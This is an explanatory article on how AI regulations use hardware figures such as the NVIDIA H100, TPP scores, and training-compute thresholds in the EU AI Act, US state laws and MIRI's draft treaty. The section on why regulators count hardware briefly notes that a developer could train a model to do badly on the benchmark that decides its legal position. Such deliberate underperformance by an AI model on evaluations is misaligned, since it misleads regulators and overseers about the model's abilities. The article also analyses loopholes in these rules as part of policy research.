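# Hardware baselines for compute and memory thresholds in AI regulation

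## What the rules measure: chips, clusters and training runs

Several laws and proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) use numbers about computing hardware to decide whom they cover. They require an export licence for chips above a certain speed, impose extra duties on developers whose models took more than a certain amount of arithmetic to train, or require groups of chips above a certain size to be registered. Drafters often take these numbers from the specifications of one real product, called the rule's hardware baseline or reference chip. They often choose the H100, an accelerator (a processor built for AI arithmetic) that the American company NVIDIA announced in 2022.

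The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that relies on the H100 throughout. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone the development of AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It would require any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered and monitored. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes (GB), which is what 16 H100s hold. Both limits are based on the H100, but they could have been based on different chips. Because a chip can gain memory without gaining speed, the choice of chip changes who has to register.

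### Why regulators count hardware

Governments would like to regulate what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. In training, chips adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit a large body of data. Developers find out what the model can do by testing it afterwards, when they have already spent the money on training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, bases much of its case for counting computation ("compute") on this timing.

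Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use because they have to plan for it, and they estimate it from the model's design and the amount of training data. The EU's AI Act relies on these estimates, since it expects developers to know before training ends whether a model will cross the legal limit. Afterwards, the compute can be checked against billing records, because cloud companies already charge by the chip-hour. A high limit also spares universities and small firms, because training runs that large are expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million.

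The link from compute to ability is the weaker half of the argument. Researchers have found scaling laws, which show a model's prediction error falling smoothly as compute, data and the number of parameters grow. Specific abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, then the scores jumped once training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and would vanish under a finer measure. The article replies that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, as with a sum that is either right or wrong. Compute therefore gives a regulator a fair idea of how good a model will be overall, but a poor idea of which specific things it will be able to do.

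Tests have problems besides their timing. Scores shift with small changes in the prompt, and they rise if the test questions were in the training data. Showing that a model lacks an ability is far harder than showing that it has one. A developer that knows which benchmark decides its legal position can train the model to do badly on it. An outside examiner also needs much deeper access to the model than someone adding up chip-hours.

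Still, training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Work on a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning it on specialised data, can improve it as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The law-journal article also cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could then match a model that took 10^25 operations using about 6 × 10^23. Some small models are also dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Zach Harned describes how a company could deliberately stay under the limit. It could train a large model that it never offers in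 the EU, use it to teach a smaller one, and sell the smaller one there with its own compute under the limit. He doubts that this would always work, because the EU can also classify models by other means.

The law-journal article concludes that a compute limit should act as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. That seems right, especially for limits on chips, which are a less direct measure of a model's abilities because chips only make a training run possible. But regulators can find and inspect chips, whereas a finished training run leaves behind only records and a model. MIRI's agreement uses both, setting training limits in operations and tracking chips to verify them.

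### A chip, a cluster or a training run

A limit on a single chip applies to the product, whoever buys it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials review exports to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. TPP measures speed, adjusted for the bit length of the numbers processed.

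A cluster limit applies to the combined performance of its chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a new US rule requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre, or a set of linked data centres, giving companies based in China and certain other countries access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

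A limit on a training run applies to the training itself, whatever chips the developer uses. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

These limits are related because a training run's total operations equal the cluster's speed multiplied by the time it runs. At their rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second and would need about 20 years to reach 10^25 operations. A cluster of 758 would need about five months. Real runs take longer because no workload keeps chips at their rated speed constantly.

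Each kind of limit has a different weakness. Buyers can get around a limit on single chips by linking more of the weaker ones. The think tank IFP, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), therefore gives more weight to performance per dollar than to performance per chip wherever buyers can network the chips in similar ways. An evader can get around a cluster limit by spreading chips over many small sites and training across the internet, a gap that MIRI meant its memory limit to close. A limit on training runs works only if someone reports the run or an inspector can reconstruct it.

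### Five quantities, with the H100 as the example

A chip's speed is the number of floating-point operations (sums and products of numbers with a fractional part) it can perform each second, measured in FLOP/s. Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, so a speed figure should specify the number format. The most important format here is FP16, which uses 16 bits per number. The H100 SXM, the version for large servers, reaches 990 TFLOP/s in FP16, or 990 trillion operations per second.

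NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s, with an asterisk. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that skips part of the arithmetic when enough of a model's numbers are zero in a regular pattern. The figure of 990 is half of that, rounded from 989.5. A technical description from NVIDIA (2022) gives preliminary figures of about 1,000 TFLOP/s for ordinary arithmetic and 2,000 with sparsity. A drafter who copied 1,979 instead of 990 would unintentionally double the limit.

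Total computation is speed multiplied by time, and its unit is FLOP. The law-journal article compares it to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the speedometer reading. The notation is easy to confuse. NVIDIA writes "FLOPS" for a speed, while Harned writes "FLOPs" for both a total and a speed. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, set limits of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a data centre, and Harned gives both in "FLOPs". A data centre running at that speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days.

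Memory capacity is the amount of data the chip can store for quick access, including the parameters of the model it is training or running. The H100 SXM has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in stacks inside the same package as the processor. In FP16 each number takes two bytes, so 80 GB can hold at most 40 billion parameters.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor reads and writes that data. NVIDIA's table gives 3,350 GB/s for the H100 SXM, which the text of the same page rounds to 3 TB/s. At the table's rate, the chip can fetch about 1.7 trillion FP16 numbers per second but perform 990 trillion operations. It therefore reaches full speed only on work that uses each number it fetches nearly 600 times, so the two figures matter for different jobs. According to IFP's analysis, processing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, the running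 of a finished model.

The last quantity is interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips. An H100 SXM exchanges 900 GB/s with its neighbours over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, and another 128 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds up all of a chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, leaving out connections to other chips in the same package, which gives 1,028 GB/s for the H100 SXM. MIRI measures the connections between separate machines. In its draft, chips count as one cluster if those connections carry more than 25 gigabits per second (about 3 GB/s) in total, though chips in the same place, or chips networked to work together, count as one cluster at any speed. MIRI chose the figure because it is below the speed of AI hardware connections and above that of almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

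### Same speed, different memory

A chip's memory can increase without any change in its speed. NVIDIA's product page lists the H200, an upgrade of the H100, with much more memory but the same speeds in every number format.

| | H100 SXM | H200 SXM |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in FP16, without sparsity | 990 TFLOP/s | 990 TFLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
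| NVLink speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Speed of 16 chips | 15,840 TFLOP/s | 15,840 TFLOP/s |
| Memory of 16 chips | 1,280 GB | 2,256 GB |

Sixteen H200s are thus exactly at MIRI's speed limit but exceed its memory limit by 76%. IFP notes that the H100 and H200 contain the same processor die, but the H100 has five stacks of HBM and the H200 has six, of a more advanced type. A manufacturer can change a chip's memory without changing its processor.

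The H200's extra memory makes a practical difference. NVIDIA reports that one H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 1.9 times as fast as one H100. This figure is preliminary, comes from the seller, and is for a task that benefits from more memory. NVIDIA also ran the H200 with batches of 32 requests and the H100 with batches of 8. Even so, a rule based only on peak computing speed would treat the two chips as identical.

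### Naming a product or stating a number

A rule can set its hardware baseline by naming a reference chip or by stating a number. MIRI's draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does both. Article II defines an H100-equivalent as the computing speed of one NVIDIA H100 SXM, which it gives as 990 TFLOP/s in FP16.

The number is less ambiguous than the name, because "H100" covers more than one product. The H100 NVL, a version for ordinary servers, is slower than the SXM, at about 835 TFLOP/s, but has more memory, at 94 GB. If MIRI had based its limits on 16 H100 NVLs, its speed limit would be 16% lower and its memory limit 17.5% higher. The specifications of a single version can also change. NVIDIA's early description of the H100 SXM gave round figures and warned that they might change before the chip shipped.

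The binding text of the American export rule of January 2026 names no chips and identifies them only by two limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. Its introduction mentions NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that fall below them. Neither limit matches the specifications of the H200, which has a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, so the example shows which chips the officials had in mind but not how they chose the limits. Numerical limits make the rule easier to check. Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory has to confirm the chips' speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, and the exporter has to explain any change in the specifications since launch.

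A rule can also use numbers to single out a product almost as precisely as naming it would. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25% American tariff on imported chips that have a TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500 and also meet a condition on memory bandwidth. The H200's TPP is near the middle of that range.

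## Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

The American tariff, the American export rules and MIRI's draft treaty all rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which rewrote the first American controls on AI chips, partly to simplify the calculations. MIRI uses the same formula to define its own unit, the H100-equivalent. The unit works well for chips of the H100's generation, but some newer chips do 4-bit arithmetic so fast that one can count as two and a half H100s or nearly four, depending on the number format.

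### The formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Neural network computation consists mostly of these operations, because each layer multiplies its inputs by the model's parameters and adds up the products. MacTOPS is a theoretical peak, which the Bureau takes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The value must be a dense figure, meaning one without sparsity.

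The factor of 2 follows the manufacturers' convention of counting one multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the datasheet. Doubling the datasheet speed would therefore usually overstate total processing performance by a factor of 2.

The bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit parameter by an 8-bit input, the bit length is 8. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

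The H100 SXM performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second in FP16. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16 = 990 × 16 = 15,840, the figure in MIRI's definition. The unrounded speed, 989.5 TFLOP/s, gives a TPP of 15,832 for both the H100 and the H200.

Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds in different formats comparable. In FP8 the H100 handles numbers half as long as in FP16 and performs twice as many operations, 1,979 TFLOP/s without sparsity, so its TPP is the same in both formats (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The Bureau gives the example of a chip with a TPP of 4,800, which could perform 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

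IFP lists the H200 at 1,979 TFLOP/s, meaning its FP8 speed, but NVIDIA's product page gives the same number for FP16 with sparsity. A reader who mistakes IFP's figure for an FP16 speed would calculate a TPP of 31,664 instead of the correct 15,832.

A chip's TPP is the same only across formats for which it has fast circuits. In FP64, which scientific computing uses more than AI does, the H100 reaches 67 TFLOP/s at best, a TPP of 4,288. When formats give different scores, the American rule uses the highest. MIRI's definition includes the formula but not this instruction.

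### Converting a chip into H100-equivalents

A chip's H100-equivalent is its TPP divided by 15,840. AMD's MI325X, which the January 2026 export rule mentions alongside the H200, performs about 1,300 TFLOP/s in FP16. Its TPP is 1,300 × 16, or 20,800, so it counts as 1.31 H100-equivalents. The table includes two other NVIDIA chips for comparison. The A100 was the flagship before the H100, and the H20 is a slower relative of the H100 that NVIDIA designed to stay within US limits on exports to China.

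| Chip | Dense speed | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 296 TFLOP/s in FP8 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| NVIDIA A100 | about 625 TFLOP/s in FP16 | about 5,000 | about 0.32 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 | 15,840 | 1.00 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 989.5 TFLOP/s in FP16 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI325X | about 1,300 TFLOP/s in FP16 | 20,800 | 1.31 |

The A100's speed and TPP in this table do not match. The speed, 625 TFLOP/s, is one eighth of the 5 petaFLOP/s that IFP gives for a server with eight A100s, which fits the A100's speed with sparsity. The TPP comes from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same think tank, and implies the dense speed of about 312 TFLOP/s. Multiplying 625 by 16 would give a TPP of 10,000, twice the A100's legal score.

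MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rates a cluster by adding up the TPP of its chips, so the conversion works for mixtures of old and new hardware. MIRI found it hard to define an AI chip because no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the draft relies on a cluster's total speed instead. Chips need monitoring if someone could configure them to train or run AI models and they together exceed the limit, whatever the manufacturer calls them.

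### Three products with one name

Besides the SXM and the NVL, NVIDIA made a third H100, the PCIe, which, like the NVL, is a card for ordinary servers. NVIDIA's July 2023 datasheet covers all three, and its current product page has later figures for the NVL.

| | H100 SXM | H100 PCIe | H100 NVL (one card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense speed in FP16 | 989.5 TFLOP/s | 756.5 TFLOP/s | 835.5 TFLOP/s |
| TPP | 15,832 | 12,104 | 13,368 |
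| H100-equivalents | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 94 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | 3,900 GB/s |
| NVLink speed | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 350 W | 400 W |

The PCIe card has as much memory as the SXM but is 24% slower and has 40% less memory bandwidth. Because the three versions differ in speed, MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows 16 SXMs, 18 NVLs or 20 PCIe cards without registration. A limit on speed should allow more of the slower cards, but the count is only right if whoever does it identifies the version correctly.

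This is easy to get wrong from the 2023 datasheet. Its NVL column lists 3,958 TFLOP/s in FP16, but according to two footnotes, that figure assumes sparsity and covers a pair of cards. A reader who missed both footnotes would calculate a TPP of 63,328 for a single NVL card, four times that of the SXM. The column was also preliminary and implied that each NVL card was as fast as an SXM, while the current page lists the card as about 16% slower.

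### Chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic

The H100 and H200, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, can calculate in FP8 but not FP4. The next generation, Blackwell, can do both, so the formula no longer gives a single value per chip. The speeds below are from IFP. The B200 and B300 figures are for chips in eight-chip servers, and the GB200 and GB300 are versions that NVIDIA links in groups of 72.

| Chip | Speed in FP8 | Speed in FP4 | TPP from FP8 | TPP from FP4 | H100-equivalents |
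|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 4,500 TFLOP/s | 9,000 TFLOP/s | 36,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| GB200 | 5,000 TFLOP/s | 10,000 TFLOP/s | 40,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 4,500 TFLOP/s | 13,500 TFLOP/s | 36,000 | 54,000 | 2.3 or 3.4 |
| GB300 | 5,000 TFLOP/s | 15,000 TFLOP/s | 40,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 or 3.8 |

The B200 and GB200 are twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so their total processing performance is the same in both formats. Colossus, xAI's main computing site, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s in June 2025. Those 230,000 chips come to about 276,000 H100-equivalents in either format.

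For the B300 and GB300, FP4 is three times as fast as FP8, so the TPP is 50% higher when calculated from FP4. The American rule uses the highest score. MIRI's draft leaves the choice open, because it defines the H100-equivalent as 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 "or" a TPP of 15,840. The two definitions agree for the H100, but if a B300 runs FP16 at half its FP8 speed, as the H100 does, it counts as 2.3 H100s under the first definition and 3.4 under the second. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, someone could own seven unregistered B300s by the first definition but only four by the second. MIRI could remove this ambiguity by copying the Bureau's instruction to use the highest score as well as its formula.

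Comparing chips by raw speed, without adjusting for bit length, would be much worse. The GB300 would count as 7.6 H100s if we divided its FP4 speed by the H100's FP8 speed, and as 15 if we divided by the H100's FP16 speed. Both ratios treat an operation on 4-bit numbers as equal to one on longer numbers.

How much the extra FP4 speed should count depends partly on whether developers can use it for training. Shorter formats cause larger rounding errors, and according to IFP, research up to about 2024 found the best trade-off for training at seven or eight bits. At the end of 2025, developers were still moving from 16-bit formats to FP8, and IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. NVIDIA had trained a 12-billion-parameter model in its own 4-bit format without losing much quality compared with FP8, but that model is small by current standards. OpenAI used some 4-bit numbers in training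 GPT-OSS, its open-weight model, but mixed them with longer ones, so the chips had to use their FP8 circuits.

The case for FP4 speed was also weak for running finished models. A chip first processes the user's prompt, and FP4 could help there because processing speed is usually the limit. It then writes the answer piece by piece, mostly waiting for data from memory. Storing the parameters in FP4 halves the data it has to fetch, but a Hopper chip can also do this while calculating in FP8, so Blackwell's faster FP4 arithmetic adds little.

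On that evidence, FP8 was the fairest basis for comparing the two generations in late 2025, and the highest TPP overstated the B300 by up to half. IFP expected more use of FP4 in 2026. If developers learn to train as well in FP4 as in FP8, TPP will understate the B300 instead, because it will count an FP4 operation as half an FP8 one when both are equally useful. Weighting by bit length is a compromise, and its accuracy depends on how developers use the chips.

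### How analysts use the unit

Adamson and colleagues count in units of NVIDIA's B300 and convert other chips by TPP. They estimate that American companies produced 3.67 million B300-equivalents in 2025, or 13.9 million H100-equivalents. These figures put one B300 at about 3.8 H100s, which is consistent with a B300 TPP of 60,000, the highest score of the faster GB300 version.

The choice affected their central example, the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that NVIDIA was reportedly preparing for China. It would have one processor die instead of the B300's two, and half the speed. Its TPP of 30,000 would be almost twice the H100's. In FP8, however, half of a GB300's speed is 2,500 TFLOP/s, only about 26% more than the H100's.

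IFP's later report on the Hopper chips switched to FP8 as its main measure and gave FP4 results alongside. Both reports estimate how much computing power made in 2026 the United States would obtain, relative to China, if no American chips reached China. The first report used TPP and estimated 31 times as much. The second estimated 21 times as much if Blackwell chips are counted at their FP8 speed and 49 times if they are counted at their FP4 speed. Huawei's chips do not calculate in FP4, so counting at FP4 speed raises only the American total. TPP gives an FP4 operation half the weight of an FP8 operation, so its ratio falls between the two. Two estimates in H100-equivalents can therefore differ by a factor of two even when they assume the same number of chips, and a reader needs to know which format each uses before comparing them.

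### The same cluster at three speeds

MIRI's draft counts the operations in a training run as either the total in the format used or the equivalent number in FP16, whichever is higher. If the conversion goes by bit length, as it does in TPP, a run of 10^24 operations in FP8 is equivalent to 5 × 10^23 in FP16 but still counts as 10^24. The same number of operations in FP32 would count as 2 × 10^24. A developer therefore cannot get a larger run approved by using a format shorter than FP16.

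The H100-equivalent does give that discount, so the two rules diverge as number formats get shorter. Take a cluster with a TPP of 253,440, or 16 H100-equivalents. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At its rated speed, the cluster would reach that total in about two years in FP16 and one year in FP8. If its chips run FP4 twice as fast as FP8, it would take six months in FP4. MIRI meant the limit on speed to make large secret runs impractically slow, but the limit gets weaker with each shorter format that developers learn to train in.

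The number of operations is also harder to check than it looks from the definition. NVIDIA says the H100 can switch between FP8 and 16-bit calculation from one layer of a model to the next, so the number depends on the mix of formats used. An inspector who knows only how many chips ran and for how long can calculate a range but not an exact total.

### Why MIRI chose speed, and what the unit leaves out

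MIRI justifies its treaty's choice of the H100 on the grounds that a chip's most important property is how quickly it performs operations, and that the H100 is a "fine and precedented measuring stick". It adds that other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory, are important in training but matter less overall.

The argument from precedent holds up, since American regulators had used TPP for two years and analysts already counted in H100s. The argument about speed is sound for training but weaker for running finished models. The H20, for example, counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, so 107 of them fit under MIRI's limit of 16. Yet Adamson and colleagues call it best in class for running models efficiently at scale, because that work depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. This doesn't matter for a rule that covers only training, but a rule meant to govern how people use finished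 models undercounts such chips badly.

The unit also does not account for the links between chips. NVIDIA advertises the GB200 as 30 times as fast as the H200 at running large models, but its TPP is only 2.5 times as high. IFP traces much of the difference to networking. NVLink connects 72 GB200s but only 8 H200s. NVIDIA's test needed many closely connected chips, and the share of their processing speed that the H200s used fell by a factor of 3.5 when the cluster grew from 8 chips to 64 over slower connections. The test also ran the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8. The 30-fold advantage falls to 5-fold when users accept slower answers, and no single number would suit all of these cases.

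Software problems can make a chip less useful than another with the same score. IFP puts the H200's processing power about 32% above that of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, so the Ascend equals about 0.76 H100-equivalents, the same as an H100 PCIe card. But IFP also reports that Huawei's software malfunctions often and is hard to fix, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. A limit in H100-equivalents counts the Ascend and the PCIe card equally, although a developer would not consider them interchangeable.

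Every H100-equivalent is a peak figure. MIRI's draft calls a cluster's total its "effective" computing capacity, but calculates it from rated speeds without allowing for utilisation, the share of the peak achieved in real work. When MIRI estimates what training runs cost, it assumes that B200s reach 50% of their FP8 speed. The peak is still the better choice for a legal limit, because an inspector can look it up without knowing what software the owner runs, and no owner can exceed it. The drawback is that 16 poorly connected H100s count for as much as 16 well-connected ones, though they may do far less work.

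## Compute limits on training runs

The EU's AI Act, three American state laws and MIRI's draft treaty all limit training runs by total operations, without naming a chip. Whoever works out the total usually does so from the hardware, and the result then depends on which chip and number format they assume.

### The limits and what they trigger

| Rule | Limit (total operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
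|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk: notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Enacted |
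| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | Prohibition | Proposal |

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before the main training run, report it to two significant figures, and explain how they estimated it. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the total implies, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

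The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to decide which models are general-purpose. A model above it that can generate language, or make images or video from text, normally qualifies, and its developer must provide documentation and have a copyright policy. The threshold is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules.

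California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), anyone who has trained or started training such a model must publish a transparency report. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

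Existing compute thresholds did not change in 2026, but more states adopted 10^26 operations. New York uses the same threshold as California, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows, but exempts academic research at accredited universities. Illinois adopted the same threshold in July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Its law is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

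Congress has not settled on a compute threshold. A June 2026 discussion draft combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $500 million in revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft was then split into separate bills. The safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, would base duties on what a system can do and was still waiting for a hearing in September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

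Anthropic has circulated its own bill, with a limit of 10^25. The investor David Sacks objected that this would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley, in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But the policy framework behind the bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover only developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If the bill keeps that condition, it would cover few startups, however much compute they used.

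MIRI's limits are much lower because MIRI wants to stop progress towards superintelligence, while the other rules mostly add duties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets them conservatively on the grounds that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. The higher limit would rule out repeating some well-known runs, including DeepSeek-R1 and the larger version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which the paper puts at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations respectively.

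### Working out the total from the chips

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the utilisation. If a cluster mixes several kinds of chip, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

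At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 4.95 × 10^18 FP16 operations per second, so they take about 2.02 million seconds, or 23.4 days, to reach 10^25 operations. In FP8, the H100's peak speed is 1,979 TFLOP/s, and the same cluster takes 11.7 days if utilisation stays at 50%.

| Limit | Time in FP16 | Time in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (MIRI, approval) | 34 minutes | 17 minutes |
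| 10^23 (EU, general-purpose) | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 (MIRI, prohibition) | 2.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | 23.4 days | 11.7 days |
| 10^26 (US state laws) | 234 days | 117 days |

Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. This cluster could therefore reach 10^26 operations in a run of normal length in FP8, but would need nearly eight months in FP16. California's law doesn't mention chips or formats, but the choice of format could in practice determine whether it ever applies to this owner.

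Utilisation affects training time even more. Erben and colleagues estimate it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Reaching 10^25 operations in FP16 takes 58 days at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%.

In a worked example in its guidelines, the Commission takes a language model's published figure of 370,000 hours on "80GB H100 GPUs" and multiplies it by 989 TFLOP/s and 50% to get 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That speed is for the SXM version in FP16. The PCIe version also has 80 GB of memory, and using its speed would give 5.0 × 10^23. Training on SXMs in FP8 would give 1.3 × 10^24. All three totals are above the 10^23 threshold, so the model's legal status is the same, but they differ by up to a factor of 2.6 for the same reported chip-hours.

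### Working it out from the model

The other method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model's design requires:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the pieces of text or other data that the model processes. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so its training takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22, operations.

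In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula's P should include only the active ones. Very long training texts add work that the formula leaves out. The formula's error is often small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Developers can use this method before training, but regulators may struggle to check it, because companies often keep a model's size and the amount of training data secret. Chips are easier to check from outside. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation in FP16, those chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a plausible length for such a run.

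The two methods are less independent than they look. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the speed at which the cluster processes training data, divided by the highest speed possible for that model and hardware. To calculate it, a developer needs to know how many operations each token takes, which is 6 × P. So:

U = (6 × P × D ÷ L) ÷ (N × H)

If we put this into the hardware formula, N, L and H cancel, leaving 6 × P × D, so a developer who measures utilisation this way will always find that the methods agree. The number format cancels too, since moving to FP8 doubles the peak speed but halves the utilisation if the training takes just as long.

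A developer with full records can calculate a compute total that does not depend on the hardware. An inspector who knows only the chip-hours has to assume a number format and a typical utilisation, and each assumption can change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

### Which operations count

If the 10,000 H100s train in FP8 for 18 days at 50% utilisation, they perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If the EU converted operations to FP16 by bit length, the total would be 7.7 × 10^24 and the developer would not have to notify it.

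The Commission rules out this conversion. Under its guidelines, developers count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". MIRI takes the higher of the number of operations in the format used and the FP16 equivalent. The two totals differ only for formats longer than 16 bits, such as FP32, where MIRI's is higher. This makes little difference to large runs because developers already do most of their training arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer.

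Erben and colleagues also recommend counting operations equally. They report that a model trained in FP32 is only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. This is a good reason not to give FP32 extra weight, but it is weaker evidence for equal counting in FP4 or shorter formats, where rounding errors are larger.

They are less consistent about BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with very simple operations on 1-bit numbers. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to about 0.16 for such models, but they get that figure by comparing the energy each operation uses, so it measures electricity, not the number of operations. A legal limit that used 0.16 would let a developer do about 38 times as much training before crossing it.

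The total also depends on which stages of the work a regulator includes. SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The Commission counts everything that contributes to the model's abilities, including generating private synthetic data (training examples written by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes failed experiments and safety tests. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data because it resembles data a developer could have bought, but they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble includes it.

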